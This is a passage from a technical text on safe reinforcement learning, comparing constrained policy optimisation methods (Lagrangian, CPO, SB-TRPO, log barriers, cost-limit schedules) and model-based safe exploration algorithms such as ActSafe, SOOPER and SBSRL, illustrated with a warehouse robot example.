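Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared the two approaches in 2019 on Safety Gym, which became a standard benchmark. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards, fragile vases and moving objects. There are three robots: Point moves on a plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles make 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

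Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as multiples of the results for unconstrained PPO.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
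| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods brought cost close to the limit but lost most of the reward, while CPO kept most of the reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. This contradicted the 2017 results, in which CPO had enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues attributed this to CPO's approximation errors and suggested that the new environments were harder. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version had used, which could explain part of the difference.

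PPO-Lagrangian failed completely on Doggo, which the averages don't show. Its return was 0.00 even after 100 million steps, although PPO without a constraint learned to walk. The constraint probably penalised the robot's clumsy first attempts before it could move well enough to avoid anything. CPO learned to move Doggo, with a return of 0.55, but its excess cost was slightly higher than unconstrained PPO's.

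### Adjusting the batch and the size of the correction

Later methods try to get more out of each update. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, proposed ESPO, which chooses between three kinds of update:

1. If the cost is clearly above the limit, ESPO only lowers the cost.
2. If the cost is near the limit, it combines the change that would raise reward with the change that would lower cost.
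3. If the cost is clearly below the limit, it only raises the reward.

Near the limit, the two changes may pull in opposite directions. ESPO measures the angle between them and collects a larger batch if the angle is more than 90 degrees, because finding a compromise then requires better estimates. In all other cases, it collects a smaller batch. For example, if it uses 40% fewer steps than usual in three quarters of its updates and 20% more in the rest, it uses 25% fewer steps overall.

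Gu and colleagues report that ESPO outperformed its baselines on reward and constraint satisfaction while using 25–29% fewer samples and 21–38% less training time. The saving is useful but small compared with the factor of H²/ζ² that an exact limit can add in small problems. Their convergence proof covers only small problems with finitely many states and actions, and it gives ESPO the same rate as an earlier method with a fixed batch size. ESPO doesn't guarantee that its policies stay within the limit during training, because it corrects a violation only after measuring it.

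Some methods address the opposite problem, an agent that obeys the constraint but accomplishes nothing. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) considers a cost limit of zero. At that limit, PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier can never decrease, because the measured cost can't fall below zero. CPO lowers the cost without regard to reward until it finds a policy with no violations, and then rejects any change that would raise the cost even temporarily. It can end up stuck with a safe policy that does nothing useful.

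SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. It uses the rest of the step to improve reward. Suppose the most cautious step would lower the cost by 8 and the step that is best for reward would raise it by 4. With β = 0.75, the update has to lower the cost by 6. A mixture with a share μ of the cautious step changes the cost by 4(1 − μ) − 8μ, so

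$$\mu=\frac{4+6}{4+8}\approx 0.83.$$

The remaining 17% of the update goes towards reward. With β = 1, the method becomes CPO.

Kanwar and colleagues compared 12 methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with 20 million steps and five seeds. The comparison included C-TRPO, an earlier method from Milosevic and colleagues, and C3PO, the same group's algorithm that approaches the cost limit gradually. C-TRPO changes how it measures the distance between policies, so that the distance grows steeply near the limit and the trust region contains only safe policies. Like CPO, it switches to reducing only the cost if a policy breaks the limit anyway. The table gives results for two of the tasks.

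| Method | Point Goal: reward | Cost | Episodes with no violation | Car Circle: reward | Cost | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 7.5 | 0.3 | 99% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 8.7 | 22 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% | 13 | 18 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% | 0.6 | 3.9 | 97% |
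| C3PO | −0.1 | 7.3 | 86% | 5.1 | 0.5 | 99% |

CPO and C-TRPO had negative rewards on Point Goal, where the robot loses points for moving away from its goal. Most of their updates were at right angles to the direction that would have improved reward, or pointed away from it, which suggests that they spent much of their training only reducing cost. SB-TRPO earned much more reward with moderate cost. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, however, CPO matched SB-TRPO in both reward and safety.

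These results come from the paper that introduced SB-TRPO and all use a limit of zero, so they can't show how C-TRPO would perform at a limit of 25. SB-TRPO doesn't directly apply to positive limits, and it didn't achieve zero cost on most tasks. After 20 million steps, it still broke the constraint in about a third of its Point Goal episodes, which would be far too often for a robot that works near people.

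### A price that rises before the violation

A log barrier raises the price before the robot reaches the limit. For a single constraint, the robot maximises

$$J_r(\pi)+\eta\,\log\bigl(d-J_c(\pi)\bigr),$$

where η now sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. A small increase in cost lowers this objective by η/(d − J_c) per unit, so that fraction does the work of the Lagrange multiplier. With a limit of 25 and η = 5, the price is 0.25 at a cost of 5 touches, 1 at 20, 5 at 24 and 50 at 24.9.

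A log barrier method must start with a policy that obeys the limit, because the logarithm is undefined above it. Its steps must also be short enough not to cross the limit. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) adjust the step size to how close the policy may already be to the limit. They prove that, with high probability, every policy during training obeys the constraint.

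This protection takes a lot of data, especially near the limit. If the gap to the limit shrinks to a tenth of its size, the robot needs about 100 times as many samples for an equally accurate update. To get within ε of the best policy, their method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ samples, so halving ε multiplies the requirement by 64. C-NPG-PDA, a comparable method that keeps violation at zero on average but not for each policy, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$, which multiplies it by 16.

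Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the extra samples to obeying the constraint throughout training. But C-NPG-PDA also relies on a simulator that can start from any state, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of obeying the constraint. The proof also rests on technical assumptions about the policy network that a designer may find hard to check. Still, if the warehouse robot has a known safe policy and many more episodes than the owner has planned, a log barrier is a better choice than a multiplier that responds only after the robot has exceeded its limit.

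### Starting with a looser limit

The opposite approach is to accept more violations early so that the agent can find a better policy. Shperberg and colleagues do this by starting with a higher cost limit and lowering it during training. This helped the agent reach its goal in RiverGrid, the first of their two river grids, but in the second, agents whose limit followed a fixed schedule ended up breaking the final limit.

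In the first grid, with five river tiles to cross and a limit of five steps in the river, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian needed the looser start to get across, and a simple calculation suggests why. If a half-trained agent moves forward with probability $q$ on each step in the river and otherwise wastes the step, its expected time in the river is $5/q$ steps. At $q=0.8$ that is 6.25 steps, which breaks the limit. An agent that heads for the goal in every episode therefore obeys the limit only if it never wastes a step, while one that stays put obeys it from the start.

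If the limit started at 10, an agent with $q=0.5$ would already obey it. The agent could reach the goal, collect the reward and improve. As the limit fell to 8, 6 and then 5, $q$ would have to rise to 0.63, 0.83 and 1, each a small improvement on a policy that already works.

In the second grid, a dry route leads around the river, but the limit is looser at first, so the agent can learn to go through the water instead. Once the limit has tightened, small changes to that policy don't produce the dry route, because the two routes differ from the first moves. The agent would have to give up a route that works before it had learned another.

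Shperberg and colleagues then developed a dynamic schedule that compares the agent's reward and cost in two consecutive windows of episodes. If either has changed by more than 10%, the agent is still learning, so the limit stays the same. If both have settled and the agent obeys the current limit, the schedule sets a new limit slightly below the cost the agent incurred. If both have settled but the agent is over the limit, the schedule adds random noise to the agent's policy to get the agent unstuck. With this schedule, both algorithms also solved the second grid.

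The larger test used the Car robot on the three Safety Gym tasks with the denser obstacles. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and each combination had five seeds. The first 95% of steps used the changing limit, and the last 5%, or 500 episodes, used the full deployment limit. The comparison runs used the deployment limit from the start.

A limit that falls linearly from 100 to 25 over 1,000 episodes permits a total cost of about 62,500, calculated as for the warehouse robot, compared with 25,000 for a constant limit of 25. The table also gives this total for the other two fixed schedules, an exponential one that falls fastest at the start and a cosine one that falls slowest at the start. The last two columns show the gains in return measured in the Safety Gym runs, relative to the same algorithm with a constant limit.

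| Schedule | Limit halfway through | Permitted cost, 1,000 episodes | Gain with PPO-Lagrangian | Gain with CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 25 | 25 | 25,000 | – | – |
| Exponential | 53 | 56,400 | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Linear | 62.5 | 62,500 | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine | 78 | 72,700 | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Dynamic | Depends on the agent | Unknown in advance | 40–900% | 15–80% |

The cosine schedule permits the most cost but didn't produce the largest gains, so allowing more violations doesn't necessarily increase reward. The dynamic schedule had the highest return on every task, with about as much extra cost during training as the linear one. PPO-Lagrangian's 900% gain is relative to a low baseline. In the 2019 comparison, the algorithm had earned only about an eighth of the unconstrained return in the environments with denser obstacles.

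The final policies from PPO-Lagrangian obeyed the deployment limit with or without a schedule. CPO's final policies often broke it, to a similar degree in both cases. The schedule therefore raised the agents' rewards but didn't help CPO obey the constraint. Since all runs had the same number of steps, the results show faster learning, at least for agents that strict limits had been holding back.

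Whether the faster learning justifies the extra violations depends on whether robot time or collisions are the greater concern. The linear schedule permits 62,500 units of cost in 1,000 episodes, the same total as 2,500 episodes at a constant limit of 25. If robot time is limited and collisions do little damage, the schedule is attractive. If collisions do serious damage, the designer should first check whether the robot would find an equally good policy under the constant limit with the additional 1,500 episodes. In the first RiverGrid example it probably wouldn't, since staying at the start satisfied the limit and gave the agent no reason to move.

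### Loosening the constraint only for unsafe states

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, modified CPO to loosen the constraint early without a schedule for the limit. Their algorithm, ESB-CPO, adds an extra term to the predicted cost of a new policy. The term applies only in states where the agent has already used up its cost budget for the episode, and its size is

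$$\frac{\alpha\,(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

times the expected future cost. The factor α falls from nearly 1 to 0 during training. The factor β is 1 as long as the agent is within its budget and drops towards 0 as it overspends.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has already touched shelves 37 or 38 times in an episode. Without discounting, β is about 0.54. When α is 0.9, the term is 4.2 times the expected future cost. It falls to about half of that cost when α is 0.5, and to only 5% when α is 0.1.

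The extra term in ESB-CPO lowers a new policy's predicted cost if the policy would make unsafe actions less likely, and raises it if the policy would make them more likely. A lower predicted cost lets ESB-CPO accept other changes that raise reward. A falling cost limit would give the same allowance in both cases.

Xu and colleagues tested ESB-CPO on four simulated tasks. In one, where a drone had to fly in circles, its return and cost were close to those of unconstrained TRPO early in training, and its cost then fell to the limit. On all four tasks, its return was about as high as that of the best constrained baseline or higher, and its final cost met the limit or came close to it. When they switched off the extra term in two tasks, the return was clearly lower and the cost slightly lower.

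They present these results as curves and don't add up the cost over training, so they don't show how many violations the extra reward required. In one task, unconstrained TRPO's cost was already close to the limit, so the limit was easy to obey. The linear schedule suits a designer who can accept only a fixed number of collisions, because its permitted total is known before training begins. ESB-CPO's allowance instead depends on α, which the algorithm adjusts based on the agent's experience.

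### Choosing these methods and spotting failure

These algorithms make sense in a simulator, or on a machine that can withstand very many minor violations. A Safety Gym run of 10 million steps has 10,000 episodes, so even a robot that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 per episode throughout would touch obstacles on 250,000 steps, whereas the warehouse owner will accept only 600 collisions.

The 200 episodes on the real floor are also too few for a multiplier to settle. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps (30 episodes) per update for Point and Car. At that rate, the warehouse robot would complete only six updates, and in the numerical example the cost had not yet risen back to the limit by the sixth. The designer should therefore do nearly all of this training in simulation and go to the real floor with a policy and a multiplier that have already settled.

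During simulated training, it helps to plot the cost, multiplier and return for every update, not only their averages. If the cost swings above and below the limit and the multiplier peaks after the cost does, the multiplier is reacting too late. Adding proportional and derivative terms is then a better first remedy than slowing the multiplier. The designer should also repeat the run with several seeds and starting multiplier values, because a single smooth curve may be luck.

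An agent that stops moving has a low cost, so its cost curve alone would look like a success, but its return stays near zero. If the multiplier is high but falling, the agent may recover by itself. If the limit is zero, the multiplier can't fall, and the designer has to change the method or reset the multiplier. Otherwise, it may help to start with a looser limit or to add the constraint that Roy and colleagues used, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes.

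A final policy's cost can also get stuck above the limit, as happened with CPO in Safety Gym and with the fixed schedules in the second RiverGrid. A schedule that reaches the deployment limit only in the last episode leaves no time to notice this, so the designer should reserve a final stretch of training at that limit. If the cost stays too high there, more of the same training may not help, because the agent may have settled on a route that can't meet the limit. A second run under the deployment limit from the start would show whether the simulator contains a safer route that the first agent never learned.

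## Exploring with a learned model and a safe policy to fall back on

The warehouse robot has only 200 episodes on the real floor, so it can't collide thousands of times to learn which turns are dangerous. A model-based method learns more from each episode, because the robot can try policies in its learned model, where a collision damages nothing. But the model has the least data about manoeuvres the robot hasn't tried, so the algorithm needs an estimate of how wrong each prediction might be.

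On the real floor, the algorithm adds that estimate to the predicted cost, which keeps the robot away from manoeuvres that might turn out badly. In the model, the algorithm uses it to find where new data would be most informative. The robot can therefore try risky manoeuvres in the model while staying cautious on the real floor. DOPE does something similar in small problems by counting past tries, but a robot whose position and speed vary continuously almost never returns to exactly the same state.

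### Measuring a model's uncertainty

Some prediction errors come from chance, such as a wheel slipping on dust, and more data can't remove them. Model uncertainty covers only the errors that come from a lack of data, and there are two common ways to measure it.

A Gaussian process, which SafeOpt uses for its safety values, can also predict motion. Suppose the robot has to learn how far it slides when it brakes at different speeds. The designer chooses a kernel $k$, a function that says how closely the slides at two speeds are related. After one braking test at speed $z_1$, the model's uncertainty at any speed $z$ is

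$$\sigma^2(z)=k(z,z)-\frac{k(z,z_1)^2}{k(z_1,z_1)+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random variation between tests. If the uncertainty is 10 cm before the test and $\sigma_w$ is 5 cm, it falls to about 4.5 cm at the tested speed. At a speed whose slide has a correlation of 0.5 with the tested one, it falls only to 8.9 cm, and at an unrelated speed it stays at 10 cm.

Gaussian processes come with a guarantee, which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* states as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

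$$|f_j(z)-\mu_{n,j}(z)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

for every combination $z$ of state and action, every state variable $j$ and every episode $n$. Here $f$ is the true average outcome, $\mu_n$ the model's prediction, $\sigma_n$ its uncertainty and $\beta_n$ a multiplier that the theory supplies. Every function inside this range is a plausible model of the robot. The guarantee requires Gaussian noise, a suitable kernel and a known bound B on the error of the initial model. (B is a bound on the error's RKHS norm, which measures its size and roughness relative to the kernel.)

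The computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. For larger problems, researchers usually train an ensemble, a handful of neural networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The spread of their predictions serves as the measure of uncertainty. An ensemble can handle camera images and long recordings, but the truth isn't guaranteed to lie within the spread, because all the networks may make the same mistake. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls its ensemble version a heuristic that its theorems don't cover.

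### Giving up reward to make more policies safe

An algorithm with a set of plausible models can classify a policy as safe if its expected cost stays within the limit in all of them. At first, the set of policies classified as safe may be small and may not contain the best one.

Suppose the limit is 5 touches per episode. The robot's usual route earns 6 points and is known to be safe. A faster route earns 10 points, but the plausible models predict anywhere from 0 to 6 touches, so the robot is not allowed to use it. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how the robot brakes. If the robot practised braking in an empty corner of the building, it would earn nothing, but the range might narrow to between 2 and 4 touches. The faster route would then join the safe set. If the practice took ten episodes, the robot would give up 60 points. The faster route earns 4 extra points per episode,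 so the robot would recover them within 15 episodes.

An agent that always picks the safe policy with the highest expected reward would never leave its usual route. Optimism about reward doesn't necessarily lead it to the empty corner, as Safe-UCB's failures showed, because the corner offers no reward. The agent needs a separate incentive to explore there.

### Gathering information first

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, give the agent that reason by ignoring reward altogether at the start. Their algorithm, ActSafe, works as follows:

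1. It starts with a set of policies known to be safe.
2. Among the policies in the safe set, it picks the one whose trajectory would pass through the most model uncertainty in total.
3. The robot runs that policy for one episode, and the algorithm updates its model and the safe set.
4. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring for information and maximises reward within the safe set.

In the theoretical version, a new policy joins the safe set if it is close enough to a policy already in it. The algorithm takes the known policy's highest cost under any plausible model, adds a bound on how much the difference in actions could raise it, and checks that the total is within the limit. If the known policy's highest cost is 3 and the limit is 5, a new policy can join if its actions could add at most 2. Once data lower the known policy's highest cost to 2, policies that could add up to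 3 can join too. This set is hard to compute, so the practical version instead requires each policy to meet the limit under the worst plausible model.

As and colleagues prove two things. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs obeys the limit on expected cost. And after enough exploration, the policy it chooses falls at most ε short of the best policy that it could reach from the starting set in K rounds of expansion. The theorem assumes that the robot's motion and its costs change smoothly with its actions, that the noise is Gaussian, that at least one safe policy is available from the start and that the bound B on the irregularity of the dynamics is correct. Leaving out constants, the exploration stage must last for $n^*$ episodes, where

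$$\frac{n^*}{\Gamma\,\beta^4}\ge\frac{(K+1)\,H^6}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The information gain Γ is the most that the data from those episodes could reveal about the environment. Doubling the episode length H multiplies the upper bound by at least 64. The robot may perform badly throughout this stage, because the theorem doesn't limit how much reward it loses before $n^*$.

### Handing over before the budget runs out

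SOOPER, from Wendl and colleagues, lets the robot work on its task from the first episode. It needs a known safe policy, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. A second policy does the exploring, and the algorithm decides at each step whether to let it continue:

1. The exploring policy proposes an action.
2. The algorithm forecasts the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy for the rest of the episode.
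3. It adds a penalty for the model uncertainty along that path.
4. If the cost so far, the forecast and the penalty add up to less than the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy takes over until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 4, the forecast is 5 and the penalty is 2. (This example leaves out discounting, which the algorithm applies to later costs.) The sum is 11, so the safe policy takes over. In later episodes, the robot collects data about this part of the floor and the penalty falls to 0.5. In the same situation, the sum is then 9.5, so exploration continues.

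The algorithm switches to the safe policy in time because it checked the previous action before allowing it. That action, followed by the safe policy, had to fit within the budget even with the penalty added. The safe policy can therefore take over at the next step without exceeding the budget, at least on average.

SOOPER trains the exploring policy in the model without any constraint. Instead, a simulated episode ends wherever the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn from there. Suppose a bold route seems to offer 9 points, but the safe policy would take over after the first 2 and earn about 3 more. The bold route is then worth about 5 points, so a more careful route that earns 7 without a handover is better. If the simulated episode didn't end early, the agent would keep planning for 9 points that it never gets.

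Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a race car. Without them, costs stayed high. The full algorithm reduced costs and used the safe policy less often as training went on.

SOOPER makes the robot explore by adding a reward bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty. The bonus encourages both the search for reward and the expansion of the safe set, so there is no separate, task-free exploration stage. Practising in the empty corner is worthwhile only if the bonus there exceeds the reward the robot gives up.

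Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER obeys the limit on expected cost in every episode. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, known bounds on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change, a correct bound B, and a model whose error range always contains the truth. The safe policy must also obey the limit in every environment that fits the initial knowledge, and a further condition limits its cost from other states. Under the same assumptions, the regret is at most on the order of

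$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}.$$

The average loss per episode goes to zero if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. This holds for very smooth kernels, where Γ grows only like a power of the logarithm of N, but may not hold for rougher ones. Unlike ActSafe's theorem, this one counts the reward lost during learning, so a long stretch of aimless exploration would add to the total loss.

SOOPER's regret is measured against the best policy that obeys the constraint, even if that policy lies across an unsafe gap like the one that stopped SafeOpt. This is possible because the proof assumes that the safe policy acts with some randomness, which gives it a small chance of taking almost any action. Data from the safe policy therefore eventually cover the actions that the best policy would take. A limit on expected cost allows such rare actions, but covering them can take a long time. If the safe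 policy's actions follow a bell curve, an action five standard deviations from its usual choice is about 270,000 times less likely than the usual choice.

### Requiring safety in every sampled model

SOOPER's penalty may be much larger than the real risk, because it adds up uncertainty along the whole path without asking whether any single model would lead to such a bad result. SBSRL, the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draws a number of complete models at random and requires a policy to be safe in each:

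1. Before learning, the algorithm draws M models from a Gaussian process.
2. After each episode, it moves any prediction that now falls outside the plausible range to the nearest edge of that range.
3. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets a slightly lowered cost limit in all M models and passes through at least a set amount of model uncertainty.
4. When no safe policy is informative enough, it stops exploring and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

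Suppose three models predict costs of 3, 4 and 6 for a policy, and the limit is 5. The average prediction is 4.3, but SBSRL rejects the policy because the third model's prediction exceeds the limit. If new data correct that model and its prediction falls to 4.8, SBSRL can accept the policy.

This works if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. With $m$ state variables, the number of models needed for that, with probability 1 − δ, is

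$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\bigl(1-e^{-m(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}\bigr)},$$

where ζ is the largest error allowed in the close model. The term $e^{-\varphi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process, with an average of zero, stays within ζ of zero everywhere. If that probability is about 14% (φ = 2), B is 1 and the algorithm may fail with probability 1%, a robot with four state variables needs about 100,000 models. With seven state variables, it needs about 180 million.

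Those numbers are probably optimistic, because ζ has to be tiny. To allow for the remaining error, the algorithm lowers the cost limit by $\zeta\sqrt{m}\,H^2c_{\max}/\sigma_w$, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a step. In an episode of 20 steps with four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, this reduction is 8,000 times ζ. To keep it to one touch per episode, the close model's error must be at most 0.000125. The experiments used only 30 models with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks, so the theorem explains why the method could work, but its guarantee doesn't cover those runs.

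SBSRL also treats exploration differently from SOOPER. The table shows which of three safe policies each method would choose.

| Policy | Reward | Information | Reward plus 0.2 × information | Reward plus 2 × information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 10 | 3 | **10.6** | 16 |
| Delivery by a new route | 9 | 6 | 10.2 | 21 |
| Braking practice | 4 | 9 | 5.8 | **22** |

With a bonus, the choice depends on the bonus's weight. A weight of 0.2 selects the delivery that teaches the robot least, and a weight of 2 makes it practise braking. If SBSRL requires at least 5 units of information, it picks the delivery by a new route, which has the highest reward among the policies that qualify. If it requires only 2, the fast delivery qualifies and the robot gives up no reward.

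The designer still has to choose the required amount. If it is so high that no policy reaches it, the algorithm treats the robot as having learned enough and turns exploration off. In simulation, very high requirements soon led to the same behaviour as no requirement, and very low ones slowed learning.

SBSRL's safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm runs obeys the limit on expected cost. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a known bound on the error of the initial model, and at least one policy that stays clearly below the limit in every model within that bound. With a smooth enough kernel, the algorithm also stops after on the order of $\Gamma^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The final policy is then within ε of the best one it could reach through a continuous series of safe policies, each slightly below the limit.

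| Algorithm | Price of enlarging the safe set | Guarantee on reward |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | A block of episodes that ignore the task | Final policy near the best reachable one |
| SOOPER | Some reward in any episode where the bonus changes the choice | Bounded total loss, compared with the best safe policy |
| SBSRL | Some reward in episodes where the most rewarding policy isn't informative enough | Final policy near the best reachable one |

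### Tests with and without pessimism

To test ActSafe with Gaussian processes, As and colleagues used two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The agent explored for ten episodes and then used the learned model to plan the swing. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring. A version that planned with the model's average prediction was unsafe, as was OPAX, an exploration method with no safety constraint. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either of them.

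SBSRL had similar results on the same two tasks, with five seeds. It kept to the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward, while a version that enforced the limit only in the average model broke it in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with either three or five episodes of pure exploration. This supports the idea that the robot doesn't need a separate stage for gathering information, though the pendulum is a very small problem.

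How SBSRL samples its models might also matter. It had no violations when it kept its original models and corrected them, but it had small violations on the cart when it drew new models after each episode. The reported averages and spreads match what one bad seed out of five would produce, so the difference could easily be chance.

ActSafe's larger tests used camera images in Safety Gym, with ten seeds and an ensemble in place of the Gaussian process. It had far fewer violations than CPO and two model-based methods, one of which, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. However, each agent first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety didn't count. In Safety Gym's standard episodes of 1,000 steps, that is 200 episodes, as many as the warehouse owner has planned in total. ActSafe justifies the warm-up as a stage that a designer could supervise.

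The experiments also included three Safety Gym tasks that gave a reward only at the goal. ActSafe did much better than a version that only pursued reward, and it broke the constraint once, in one of the three tasks. This shows that seeking information helps when rewards are rare, but it isn't clear evidence about the safe set, since the reward-seeking agent could have failed simply because it rarely found a reward.

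Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other algorithms on five simulated tasks. Each agent started with a safe policy trained under slightly wrong physics, such as the wrong pole length, and continued learning under the correct physics. They ran five seeds and recorded the highest average cost at any point in training. SOOPER was the only algorithm to stay within the cost limit on all five tasks. Wherever another algorithm also stayed within the limit, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more.

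A further test showed that the safe policy also helps with learning. The test halved the radius of the goal in a navigation task, so a policy trained on the larger goal was safe but often missed. SOOPER started from that policy and learned the harder task. When the exploring policy started from scratch, it failed to learn within 200 episodes, even with the same safe policy to fall back on. SAILR, which started from the trained policy but fell back on a simple braking rule, obeyed the constraint but learned more slowly. For the warehouse robot, a policy that can already deliver goods is therefore a better fallback than an emergency stop, as long as it is safe.

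### A race car on real tyres

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. A collision's cost was the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash counted much more than a light touch. The safe policy came from a physics simulator that didn't match the real car exactly. Over five seeds, the car learned to earn roughly twice the safe policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. In a second experiment, the safe policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving instead, and SOOPER improved on that policy too.

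SBSRL's test used a similar car and task, with a budget of 15 that allowed light contact with the tyres. Motion tracking and steering were both delayed, so the model took in several past measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all. That was too many for a Gaussian process to handle well, so the test used five neural networks instead. SBSRL first trained on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then learned for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. It earned more reward than the original policy and stayed within the budget. A version that enforced the limit only on the average of the five networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

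In simulation, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also compared SBSRL with SOOPER on five tasks, with 25 runs each. SBSRL stayed within the limit in all of them and earned more reward. Manuel Wendl and Yarden As worked on both algorithms, so they presumably knew how to set up SOOPER properly. But As and Andreas Krause are co-authors of all three papers, so these results are not independent evidence for the approach as a whole.

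The race car results are still encouraging for the warehouse. Learning took a few dozen episodes, which is within the owner's allowance of 200, whereas the methods without a model took millions of steps. However, the episode count excludes the simulation or recorded driving used to produce each safe policy, and a toy car among tyres is a much simpler setting than a warehouse with hundreds of shelves.

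### Too much and too little caution

SOOPER uses one weight for the uncertainty penalty on cost and others for the exploration bonus. Wendl and colleagues varied both kinds of weight on the cart task.

With a larger penalty, the agent obeyed the constraint more consistently and was better protected against mistakes in the model, but it earned modestly less reward in this task. SOOPER's theorem, however, requires a penalty weight far above the practical range. With a discount of 0.99, seven state variables, noise of 0.1, a multiplier β of 5 and costs of at most 1, the required weight is about 18,000. An uncertainty of just 0.001 at a single step would then add 18 to the forecast, which exceeds a budget of 10, so the safe policy would take over at once. Anyone who uses SOOPER on a real robot has to pick a smaller weight and give up the formal guarantee.

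An intermediate exploration bonus worked best. When the bonus was too small, the agent didn't enlarge its safe set enough to find the good policies, and when it was too large, the agent kept visiting unfamiliar states and neglected the task. The choice mattered less in longer runs, because the bonus shrinks as more data reduces the uncertainty. With 200 episodes, the warehouse designer can't rely on this and should tune the bonus in simulation.

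SBSRL becomes more cautious as it samples more models, since each additional model is another chance to reject a policy. On the cart task, five networks were enough to stay within the limit. With more networks, SBSRL stayed further below the limit but got slightly less reward.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

All of these algorithms can fail if the model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. Suppose SOOPER's penalty should be 2, but the networks agree so closely that it is only 0.5. The algorithm then calculates 9.5 instead of 11 and lets the robot continue when it should switch to the safe policy. The forecast for the safe policy comes from the same model, so that policy may also do worse than expected once it takes over.

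SBSRL has no better protection against a shared mistake. If all five networks have learned only from dry floors, they may all predict normal braking on a wet patch, and the policy passes every check. The robot also has no incentive to test its brakes there, because SBSRL treats the networks' agreement as a sign that their predictions are accurate. It discovers the error only if its route happens to cross the patch. ActSafe would make the same mistake when it decides which policies belong in the safe set.

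A Gaussian process can also be overconfident if the designer underestimates B or chooses a kernel that is too smooth. For example, a floor that changes abruptly from concrete to polished tile breaks the assumption that similar positions lead to similar motion. The failure probability δ doesn't cover this error, because it is valid only if the kernel and B are right. Even then, a δ of 1% is the chance that the guarantee fails at some point in the whole run, not the share of episodes that go wrong. If the true dynamics lie outside the plausible range, the robot could break the limit in many episodes in a row.

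The versions that planned with an average model ignored uncertainty everywhere, which is probably easier to notice than overconfidence in one corner of a building. Wendl and colleagues also added random disturbances to SOOPER's actions, up to an eighth of their full range in either direction, which broke the assumption of additive Gaussian noise. SOOPER stayed safe without losing performance. They attribute this to a safe policy that was cautious enough, which suggests that a wide safety margin in the fallback policy can compensate for some errors in the model.

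Overestimating the model's uncertainty does less damage than underestimating it. The robot hands over to the safe policy too early and the safe set grows slowly, which wastes episodes but doesn't cause collisions. If the designer has to guess, it is better to start with a high estimate and lower it as the model's predictions prove accurate.

Before the robot explores the warehouse, the designer can run the safe policy for a few episodes and check how often the real outcome falls within the model's predicted range. If a range that should contain 95% of outcomes contains only 80%, the designer should widen it. But these episodes test the model only where the safe policy goes, and the robot will explore elsewhere. The designer should therefore repeat the check as the robot moves into new areas, and watch for collisions that the model predicted would almost never happen.

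For shelf collisions, a SOOPER-style handover to a cautious delivery policy is reasonable, since the owner has accepted some light damage while the model improves. It doesn't suit the gate rule, because all three theorems bound only the average cost.

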